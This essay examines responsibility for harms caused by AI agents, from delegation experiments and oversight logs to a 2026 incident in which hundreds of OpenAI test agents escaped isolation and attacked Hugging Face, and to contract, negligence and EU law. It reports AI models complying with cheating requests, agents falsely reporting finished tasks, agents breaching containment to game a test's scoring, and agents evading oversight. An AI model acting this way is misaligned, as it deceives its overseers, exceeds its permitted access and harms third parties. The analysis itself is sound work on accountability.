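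Someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" in this game has little excuse, because the only way to earn more is to lie. Outside the laboratory, the same instruction can be innocent, since a business can raise its profits honestly and a taxpayer can reduce her tax bill legally. What the taxpayer does afterwards may show more about what she meant. If she wanted only a legal saving, she has a reason to check how the agent got it and to object if it lied. If she takes the money and never checks, other people can reasonably suspect that she found the vague instruction convenient.

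### When the agent does as it is told

In a third study, which used a die game, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. They judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the AI model to cheat more. But the AI models were more likely to comply. Across this study and another in which people reported income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in the tax game.

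A dishonest manager who gives orders to people risks that someone will refuse. If the orders go to a machine that nearly always obeys, nobody else can stop the plan, and the person who gave the instruction has even less reason to share the blame with others.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In the die game, three of the four AI models still mostly cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. They mostly stopped only when an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls came after the principal's instructions. This is a problem for a proposal that relies on agents to follow distant reasons, since fairness is a distant reason and the ban was a specific rule. General reminders worked better in the tax game. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. For now, anyone who cares about a value should probably also write down the acts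 it most obviously rules out.

### Does delegation make people feel less responsible?

Besides giving vague instructions, people can avoid feeling responsible by having an AI carry out their decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then make the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% chose this option even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less money.

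People with a generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that those who chose it were not simply less generous to begin with. People who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to choose it. To check whether ChatGPT's apparent agency mattered, Tontrup and Sprigman ran the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead. They conclude that people used ChatGPT to unload some of their responsibility.

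People may also delegate when they have nothing to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could choose between two real donations, one for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin supplements for seven. In the first experiment, 17% of those who could hand the choice to an AI system did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could hand it to another person. In the second, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%.

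People who delegated said they felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to AI. People who were offered an AI system also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech think these people were talking themselves into a convenient belief. The difference was only 0.18 on a five-point scale, so this can't be the whole explanation.

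Other results are less gloomy. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found no significant difference between how people delegated to machines and how they delegated to other people. Participants' choices seemed to depend on what would be best for the person affected. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early results from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. When people delegated to an AI agent they fully controlled, they became more generous in a game much like Tontrup and Sprigman's but cooperated less in three other games. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more.

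Delegation does not always make people behave worse, but it can make them feel less responsible than they are. Someone who keeps $8 and lets ChatGPT send $2 has still decided to keep $8. Writing down the instructions and the reasons for them could help, because people find it harder to disown a decision they have had to justify.

### Logs that nobody can read

All of this depends on someone checking what the agent did. If the secretary agent handles 30 messages an hour in a 40-hour week, its log has 1,200 entries. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take the group leader six hours and forty minutes.

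Reading a sample would not help much. If she picked 30 entries at random, she would have only about a one in five chance of seeing any of the nine refusals to students, and any she saw would probably look reasonable. A count would be far more useful. She would notice the problem immediately if the agent reported that it had declined nine of 12 requests from students but only four of 40 from everyone else.

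Baum and colleagues also argue that people must be able to see patterns across many acts. A system that produces a million explanations nobody can read fails their test, even if every explanation is correct. But a count shows only the patterns someone thought to count, and the leader may not have thought of students. The students would notice sooner if they knew an agent was declining their requests, but they would also need to feel able to complain. Baum and colleagues accept that good records alone do not give people the standing or the resources to object.

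Baum and colleagues think people should put off using a high-risk system until they can inspect it properly. They think the evidence suggests that current systems fail to meet this standard, but they do not accept that as a reason to lower it. One study they cite found agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would make even a short log misleading.

Under this reply, someone who chooses to use a system that nobody can oversee cannot later use the lack of oversight as an excuse. But waiting for perfect records of what a system does can also do harm. The hospital's program would save 20 patients for every one it harmed, so a hospital that knew this might reasonably install it before such records existed.

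People can often keep most of the benefit of an agent while giving it less to do. The group leader could let it handle everything except refusals to students, which it would only draft. She would then read about nine messages a week before they went out and would know which students were still waiting to see her.

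## Many machines, many people and one outcome

The group leader has only one agent, and her students know whom to complain to. A large company may run thousands of agents at once, and the people who built, tested and launched them may each have done a small part of the work. If the agents together cause serious harm, each of these people can truthfully say she contributed very little to it.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

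Finding out who did what is part of the difficulty, but responsibility can be hard to assign even after everyone knows. Suppose one employee knows that a test environment has a weak spot, another knows that a new model is unusually persistent, and a third knows that nobody will be on duty at the weekend. Each fact alone is a modest worry, and nobody has combined all three into what would be a good reason to postpone the test.

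### What fast communication adds

People who plan something together have to talk, which takes time. Suppose forty hardware shops buy from the same supplier, and one owner wants them all to stop ordering until the supplier cuts its prices. Ringing the other owners would take her an afternoon, and any of them could refuse or warn the supplier.

Now suppose the shops' purchasing agents can message each other. One agent proposes the boycott to two others, and every agent that receives the proposal adopts it and passes it to two more within three seconds. All forty join within 15 seconds. The owners wanted lower prices, but none of them proposed a boycott or had a chance to object to one.

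In the Flash Crash, trading programs drove prices down without a common plan. The purchasing agents do have one, though no person made it. Each owner can also say that the supplier would have coped with losing her orders alone. That is a poor excuse if she knowingly joined a boycott, but a much better one if she didn't know about it. If she didn't know, her responsibility depends mainly on whether she should have expected the agents to coordinate and whether she could have kept them from messaging each other.

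### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

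The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into practice software through a particular weakness and bring back data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents begin using the main message board |
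| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Activity on the message board drops sharply |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI therefore found out no later than 21 July, the date the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives for OpenAI's announcement.

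The agents organised themselves quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 of them had sent over a thousand messages. One agent later handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of the work to others. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. They arrived at about nine a minute on average, so nine or ten people would have had to read day and night to keep up, and each would have seen only a fraction of the conversation. METR's investigators had a similar problem afterwards and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so their counts are approximate.

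However, any one of the 70,000 messages was reason enough to stop the test, because the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. The first message on the main board came on a Wednesday evening, more than two days before the attack began on the Saturday. An alarm for any contact between agents might have given people plenty of time to intervene, however fast the agents were. It is harder for outsiders to judge how easily OpenAI could have built one.

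### The dispute over responsibility

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in August. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "without proper safeguards" highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The statement makes the danger depend on safeguards, which people choose, so it is less of an excuse than "that no human directed" sounds on its own.

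California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his suit in San Francisco on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without protections that it builds into its public models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social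 value.

No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK reported the case. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If the whole attack were one violation, the two named defendants would owe $5,000 between them. If each of the 700 agents committed a separate violation, they would owe $3.5 million. Both sums are small for a company as large as OpenAI, so the court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

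According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This might be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. The reply may help California, because a careful developer would guard against a danger that every major developer has identified. It would help less if the others identified the danger only after July.

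### Foreseeing what nobody directed

If a farmer leaves a gate open and his bull wanders onto the road and injures a cyclist, the farmer may be to blame even though he did not send the bull there, because he should have expected it to wander. Similarly, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which shows that no person intended the attack, but someone may still be to blame if they should have expected it.

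The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable. A farmer who can't predict where his bull will go has more reason to shut the gate, and a developer likewise has more reason to restrict models whose behavior it can't predict.

OpenAI had tried to contain the agents by isolating them. The attempt suggests that the company foresaw some danger, and is also evidence of care. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the precautions were good enough for the models it was testing.

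As with the hospital's program, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends on how one describes it. OpenAI could surely have foreseen that some agents would try to cheat on a test, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. It would have been much harder to foresee that 700 agents would organise an attack on this particular company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that it felt "very weird and unprecedented".

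A description between these two is that agents might escape and attack someone else's computers. It is specific enough to suggest precautions, such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which make sense whether one agent escapes or 700. So "entirely foreseeable" may be too strong, but OpenAI did not have to foresee the size of the attack to be at fault.

California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed attacks. Some of the incidents came to light only after July, and an incident could have warned OpenAI of the attack only if it happened earlier and someone at the company knew or should have known about it.

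According to the state, one of the alleged incidents happened earlier, in June, when OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI also asked METR to look at activity starting on 26 June, 11 days before the first test runs, and this included what METR calls "precursor activity". These facts support California's case, though a sign that investigators recognise in August may have looked unremarkable in June.

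### Researchers, managers, the company and the machines

The researchers who ran the test were closest to it, so they had a duty to check that the agents stayed isolated and to stop the test if the isolation failed. A researcher who saw a warning and ignored it is to blame. One who ran an approved test in an environment that colleagues had called safe has a good excuse, but should still explain what she did.

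People outside OpenAI also contributed to the attack. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones whose tasks turned out to be impossible. The developers of ExploitGym had included these tasks by mistake, and such tasks are not always easy to spot. It would be harsh to blame the developers for the attack, just as it would be harsh to blame an examiner who set an unanswerable question if the students broke into a neighbour's house to look for the answer.

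Managers normally decide in advance how many agents to run at once, which protections to leave out, and how many people monitor them. If California's allegations are true, managers probably deserve more blame than the researchers who carried out their decisions.

It is unclear how far up the company responsibility extends. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names both OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive. Altman is accountable for how OpenAI decides what is safe to test. To blame him for the attack, people would need evidence that he knew, or should have known, that the precautions were inadequate.

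Bonta blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Blaming culture can obscure who is responsible just as much as blaming rogue machines can. A company's culture is largely what its managers reward and tolerate, so the accusation needs evidence of particular decisions. It would be convincing if, for example, a manager had heard that the isolation was weak and approved the test anyway to save a week.

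The company can be responsible even if none of its employees did anything very wrong. The three employees who each knew one worrying fact may all have done their jobs well. But their company could have required someone to collect such facts before every dangerous test, and people can reasonably blame it if it did not. The company can also compensate the victims and change its procedures, which a junior researcher cannot do.

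*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta said at a press conference that "OpenAI is responsible" and rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". This is a good answer to anyone who blames only the agents, but it leaves open who inside OpenAI is responsible for what. If the company pays a penalty and no manager has to explain a decision, the same people may well make the same decisions again.

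The agents caused the attack more directly than anyone else. They are also not entirely like a faulty lift, since METR found that agents joined in despite recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. Most people would blame employees who did that.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society can give an AI system obligations, and sanctions for breaking them, without first deciding whether it is conscious. The paper compares such a system to a ship, which a court can seize and sell under maritime law to pay for harm the ship has caused, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies.

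The comparison works best for an AI agent whose owner no longer exists or cannot be found. OpenAI is easy to find, and its test agents had no assets that a court could sell as it can sell a ship. Many of the agents' runs also ended on 12 July. OpenAI can retrain the models or stop using them. A sanction against the agents would add little to that and might distract people from the company.

When responsibility is divided in this way, holding one party more responsible does not make another less so, as with the group leader and her agent's developer. Their shares need not add up to 100%.

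### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) assume that the shares of responsibility add up to a whole. They offer a proof that when AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four reasonable requirements, which they call axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Anyone with a share of responsibility had some effect on the outcome |
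| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what she did and knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share reaches some minimum size |
| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 |

The theorem is about feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, the treatment program advises a physician, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic program. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, which is three here.

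They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest result for any AI agent in a loop with people. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the loop do, so only they can have a share of the responsibility.
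2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, because the AI agents act partly on information that the others lack.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can be larger than 1 − *A*.
4. So the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
5. If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, and completeness fails.

With three members, the threshold is two-thirds. If *A* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and better explanations cannot close this gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

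The foreseeability bound is the least believable axiom. A drunk driver may have only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on her way home. If she does kill someone, under this axiom she bears at most a thousandth of the responsibility, so completeness fails even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is not true in the driver's case.

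The theorem also nearly reverses the problem of many hands, which is that adding people to a real organisation usually makes responsibility harder to allocate. The threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so adding members makes responsibility easier to allocate, because more people and machines can hold a share. Non-vacuity corrects this only partly, by requiring that at least one share is not tiny.

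Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They note that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. The model's assumptions fit the attack on Hugging Face poorly.

| What the theorem assumes | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| A feedback loop that includes people | Agents responded to each other, apparently without anyone at OpenAI reading or replying |
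| An outcome that only members of the loop affect | People outside the loop chose the test and launched the agents |
| A fixed pattern of who influences whom | The group grew to about 1,200 agents within days |
| Feedback that settles down | Messages increased until 11 July, partly because OpenAI launched more agents |

So the theorem does not show that nobody can be responsible for the attack, because a group without a loop that includes people never crosses its threshold, however autonomous the agents are. But the theorem also implies that if OpenAI had employed someone to read and answer the agents' messages, that could have created such a loop and made responsibility impossible to allocate. It is hard to believe that giving a person a chance to step in would leave nobody responsible.

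People were arguably in a slower loop, in which researchers study what agents do, change the AI models and the tests, and then study the new results. But the model treats the way people make decisions as fixed during the period it covers, so it leaves out any decision to redesign or delay the test. Those decisions matter most to California's case.

Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for a group as a whole to have caused the outcome. A company is such a group. California has sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and its complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later.

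## How the law assigns the consequences

California had to sue OpenAI rather than its agents, because a court can make only people and organisations pay. No AI system yet counts as a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). So when a machine does something with legal consequences, a court has to connect the act to a person or organisation. It may treat the act as their own, or make them pay because they were careless, or even though they were careful. Speed matters much more in some of these cases than in others.

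### A contract that nobody read

Suppose the supplier refuses to cancel the 4,800 pallets and bills the owner of the hardware shops. She replies that she never agreed to buy them. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own software made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that software, which could no longer look up prices elsewhere and stopped placing orders. The remaining orders ran out. On 19 April, the exchange's system calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought the currency Ethereum for them at the best price on offer.

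That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had also run short of information. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a default price of 10 bitcoins for one unit of Ethereum so that it would always have a price to use. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 units for roughly 3,093 bitcoins. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoins each, they would have fetched about 12. The next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible.

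Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, so this defence was harder to apply than it would be against a shopkeeper who watches a customer write an extra zero on a cheque and says nothing.

The trial judge looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. On appeal, four of the five judges extended the relevant period to the moment the contract was made. Otherwise, a trader who discovered a fault later and left his program running to profit from it could plead that he was innocent when he wrote the program.

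The majority then asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his default price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They decided he hadn't. He thought such a trade unlikely, and had chosen the price mainly to keep his program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how well the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. So B2C2 won its contract claim, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust for it.

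The majority wrote that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", so a programmer need not have foreseen the exact mistake. It is enough if he foresaw that type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it.

### A second look at the trade

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening that night. Boonen's email showed that he recognised a major error as soon as he saw the trades. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept whatever an obvious malfunction produces.

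The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each contract. If a court imagined them meeting on a trading floor, it would be giving them a final chance to reject the trade, which they had not bargained for.

Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 kept a windfall that it knew had come from a breakdown. The majority's rule is more predictable, and an exchange can protect itself by writing a better contract. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the agreement. That is a good reason to hold Quoine to its terms, though doing so is less fair to the two buyers, who had not written them.

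Mance's remedy also depends on time, because the faster machines resell what they buy, the less often a court can undo a mistake without hurting someone else. He accepted that a judge might refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoins. B2C2's software had already generated sales of almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, though nobody argued that those sales should prevent cancellation.

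### Agents that choose their own terms

B2C2's program always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges could learn a lot by asking what its programmer had in mind. When an AI agent interprets instructions for itself, its choices are harder to trace to anyone's thoughts. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* asks whether it stretches the idea of intention too far to say that the user intended the terms such an agent chose. It quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an agent cannot supply the intention a contract needs.

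If the owner could escape a contract because her instruction, "Keep the shelves stocked", was vague, she could disown any order she came to regret, including sensible ones. Few suppliers would deal with her agent on those terms.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a simpler approach. The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted it in 2024 for governments to use in their own legislation. It covers both predictable and unpredictable systems. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot avoid this merely because the result was unexpected.

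On its own, this would leave the owner with the bill. An optional article gives her a way out if two things are true:

1. She could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

The second condition looks easy to meet, since a supplier that normally sells a few shops 200 boxes of goods a day should suspect that they do not want 4,800 pallets of screws. But the supplier's software may have accepted the orders at two in the morning, before anyone there could suspect anything. The article does not specify when the supplier must have known, so the disagreement in Quoine could arise again. The first condition may be harder for her to meet, because she knew that software can repeat a mistake.

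The Model Law has no force until a country adopts it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build on it. Businesses can also settle the question themselves by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers a working draft of terms they could use, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. The hardware owner and her supplier could agree that any order above a certain size needs a phone call.

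### Machines that speak for a company

An automated system can also cause trouble by giving wrong information. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations. According to Blycha and colleagues, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and rejected it.

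Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answers was weak. The airline chose to answer customers through a chatbot, and a customer has no reason to treat an answer from the airline's own system as someone else's opinion. The speed of the answer made no difference to the airline's responsibility.

The law governing human agents offers a more promising defence, that the agent exceeded its authority, but this may fail if the supplier didn't know about the limit. Suppose the owner privately tells a human buyer to spend no more than $500, but introduces him to the supplier as the person who does her purchasing. If he spends $2,000, she may still have to pay, because she led the supplier to believe that he had the authority to spend it. A private limit on an AI agent would probably be just as hard for her to rely on.

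In the filing for its planned share sale, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic warns investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions could bind its user. The company adds that it may face claims over harm its agents cause, even if a customer set them up. In Mobley v Workday, a 2024 case about software for screening job applicants, an American judge likewise allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that the software company had acted as the employer's agent.

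### The kind of harm must be foreseeable

Contract law helps the supplier because the supplier was dealing with the owner. A stranger harmed by the machine usually has to show negligence, meaning that someone caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, but only in its general kind. Blycha and colleagues cite Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), among other cases, for this rule. Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The workmen could not have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held it was enough that they could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

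The hospital's head of IT was at fault for much the same reason, because she could have foreseen the kind of harm, though not the update that led to it.

Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have put people on notice that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. In their view, a company therefore can't use an agent's unpredictability to deny that the harm was foreseeable. They say the same about harm from agents that employees use without approval, since directors ought to know that such use is common.

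This argument is convincing if the incidents resemble the harm. A company that has read about agents deleting databases should expect that its own might do the same, but not necessarily every strange thing an agent could do.

### How speed changes what counts as careful

People may reasonably ignore some risks they foresee. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and it struck a woman in the street. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only a handful of times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent.

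American lawyers often express the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone is negligent if she leaves out a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a firm runs an automated system that has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious fault. The fault would cause 10,000 wrong acts before anyone stopped it, and each would cost other people $100. The total loss would be $1 million, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A safeguard that would prevent the whole loss costs $50,000 a year. Under Hand's formula, the firm is not negligent if it does not install the safeguard.

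If the firm makes the system faster, people still need just as long to stop it, so the number of wrong acts grows in proportion to its speed.

| Speed | Wrong acts in one fault | Loss from one fault | Expected loss per year | Negligent to omit the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| 5 times as fast | 50,000 | $5 million | $50,000 | Borderline |
| 100 times as fast | 1 million | $100 million | $1 million | Yes |

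A firm that was careful enough last year may be negligent this year because it installed a faster machine and changed nothing else, even though a fault is no more likely and each wrong act does no more harm.

A firm must still look for a cheaper safeguard when one costs too much. Suppose a $5,000-a-year alarm would let staff stop the fault in a tenth of the time. At the original speed, the alarm would cut the expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000. That saves $9,000, more than the alarm costs, so the firm is negligent if it doesn't install it. At a hundred times the speed, the expected loss would still be $100,000 with the alarm, so the firm would need the $50,000 safeguard as well.

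The formula is less precise than it looks. Nobody knows that a new AI agent has a 1% chance of failing, and some losses, such as a death, are hard to price. Courts rarely calculate it with real numbers. The losses may also stop growing, as they would if the supplier ran out of pallets. Still, the formula explains why speed matters when judging whether someone took enough care.

### Paying without having been careless

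At the original speed, the firm is not negligent for leaving out the $50,000 safeguard. If the alarm is not available either, the firm's victims bear the loss themselves. Strict liability would make the firm pay whether or not it was at fault.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain harms caused by defective products, which now include software, even without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

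Blycha and colleagues point out that, under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers its ability to keep learning after it is sold. This weakens the excuse Matthias imagined for his lift's manufacturer, that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A manufacturer that sells a product designed to learn can't blame the learning on someone else.

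The directive mainly protects individuals who suffer injury or damage to private property. The family of the patient who died when his heart monitor went silent might have a claim against the maker of the security program, but they would have to show that the program was defective. That would be difficult if the program offered an exemption for medical equipment and the hospital had failed to switch it on. The directive would not cover the hardware owner's loss, because it is a business loss.

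Extending strict liability to deployers is more controversial. One argument for it is that a victim often can't find out what went wrong, because the deployer has the logs. Another is that it would make deployers take into account harm they can't cheaply prevent. Suppose running the system earns the firm $8,000 a year after its own costs, while the expected harm to other people is $10,000. Under the negligence rule, the firm keeps its $8,000 and other people lose more than it gains. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay out $10,000, so it would stop running the system. It would not buy the $50,000 safeguard under either rule. So strict liability can change how much firms use a machine without changing how carefully they use it.

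This matters for fast machines because a company can easily run many of them. A firm that runs a thousand agents, each with every safeguard worth buying, may still do a great deal of harm in total. A court that asks only whether the firm was careful with each agent would not consider that total harm.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could stop deployers from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure their exposure. In the example, a single fault at the higher speed costs $100 million, which would bankrupt most firms before they had compensated everyone. Making such a firm strictly liable would do little for its victims unless it had to carry insurance.

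Strict liability can also discourage the use of beneficial machines. The hospital's program seriously harms one patient for every 20 it saves. If the hospital had to pay for each patient harmed but received nothing for those saved, the program could look like a bad investment. This might not deter the hospital, which already has strong reasons to save its patients, but it could deter a company with less interest in the people it helps.

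Strict liability for deployers seems most justified when a machine harms strangers who gained nothing from it and could not have protected themselves. It is less clearly needed between businesses like the owner and her supplier, who can agree in advance who pays for a mistake.

### A duty to make oversight possible

Liability usually comes after harm, but legislators can also require people to control a machine whether or not it has hurt anyone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must give this job to competent people.

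These duties do not yet apply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will never have to meet these duties, because the rules mainly cover safety components and systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

Under EU law, an agent's duties depend more on what it does than on how clever it is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections as high-risk. An agent that answers customers and processes refunds normally has lighter duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The hardware owner's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk either, however fast it ordered.

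If a recruitment agent rejects 200 applicants a minute and its supervisor needs four minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 800 people will have been rejected by then. It would be odd to call this effective oversight just because she has a stop button. If the agent held every rejection for a day before sending it, she could stop all 800. A requirement that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" should therefore oblige its provider to allow for how slowly people react. Otherwise a company could meet its duty by hiring someone to take the blame for faults they couldn't stop in time.

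Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these rules suit systems meant to work largely without people. They argue that the Act's drafters assumed a system's risks stay fairly stable after a company starts using it, whereas an agent's behaviour can change as it works. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also warn that an agent trained by trial and error may learn to evade oversight. If they are right, Article 14 would in effect keep some agents off the European market, which may be the correct result for an agent that decides who gets a job.

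### "The AI did it"

Some lawmakers have ruled out the excuse that Air Canada tried. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Similarly, under the Model Law, a party that breaks a legal rule does not escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

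AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that her system did not cause the harm, that she could not have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly at fault. If the hardware owner faced a claim in California, she could not use the defense that her agent chose the orders by itself, but she could argue that no sensible shop owner would have expected a supplier to change its codes without notice.

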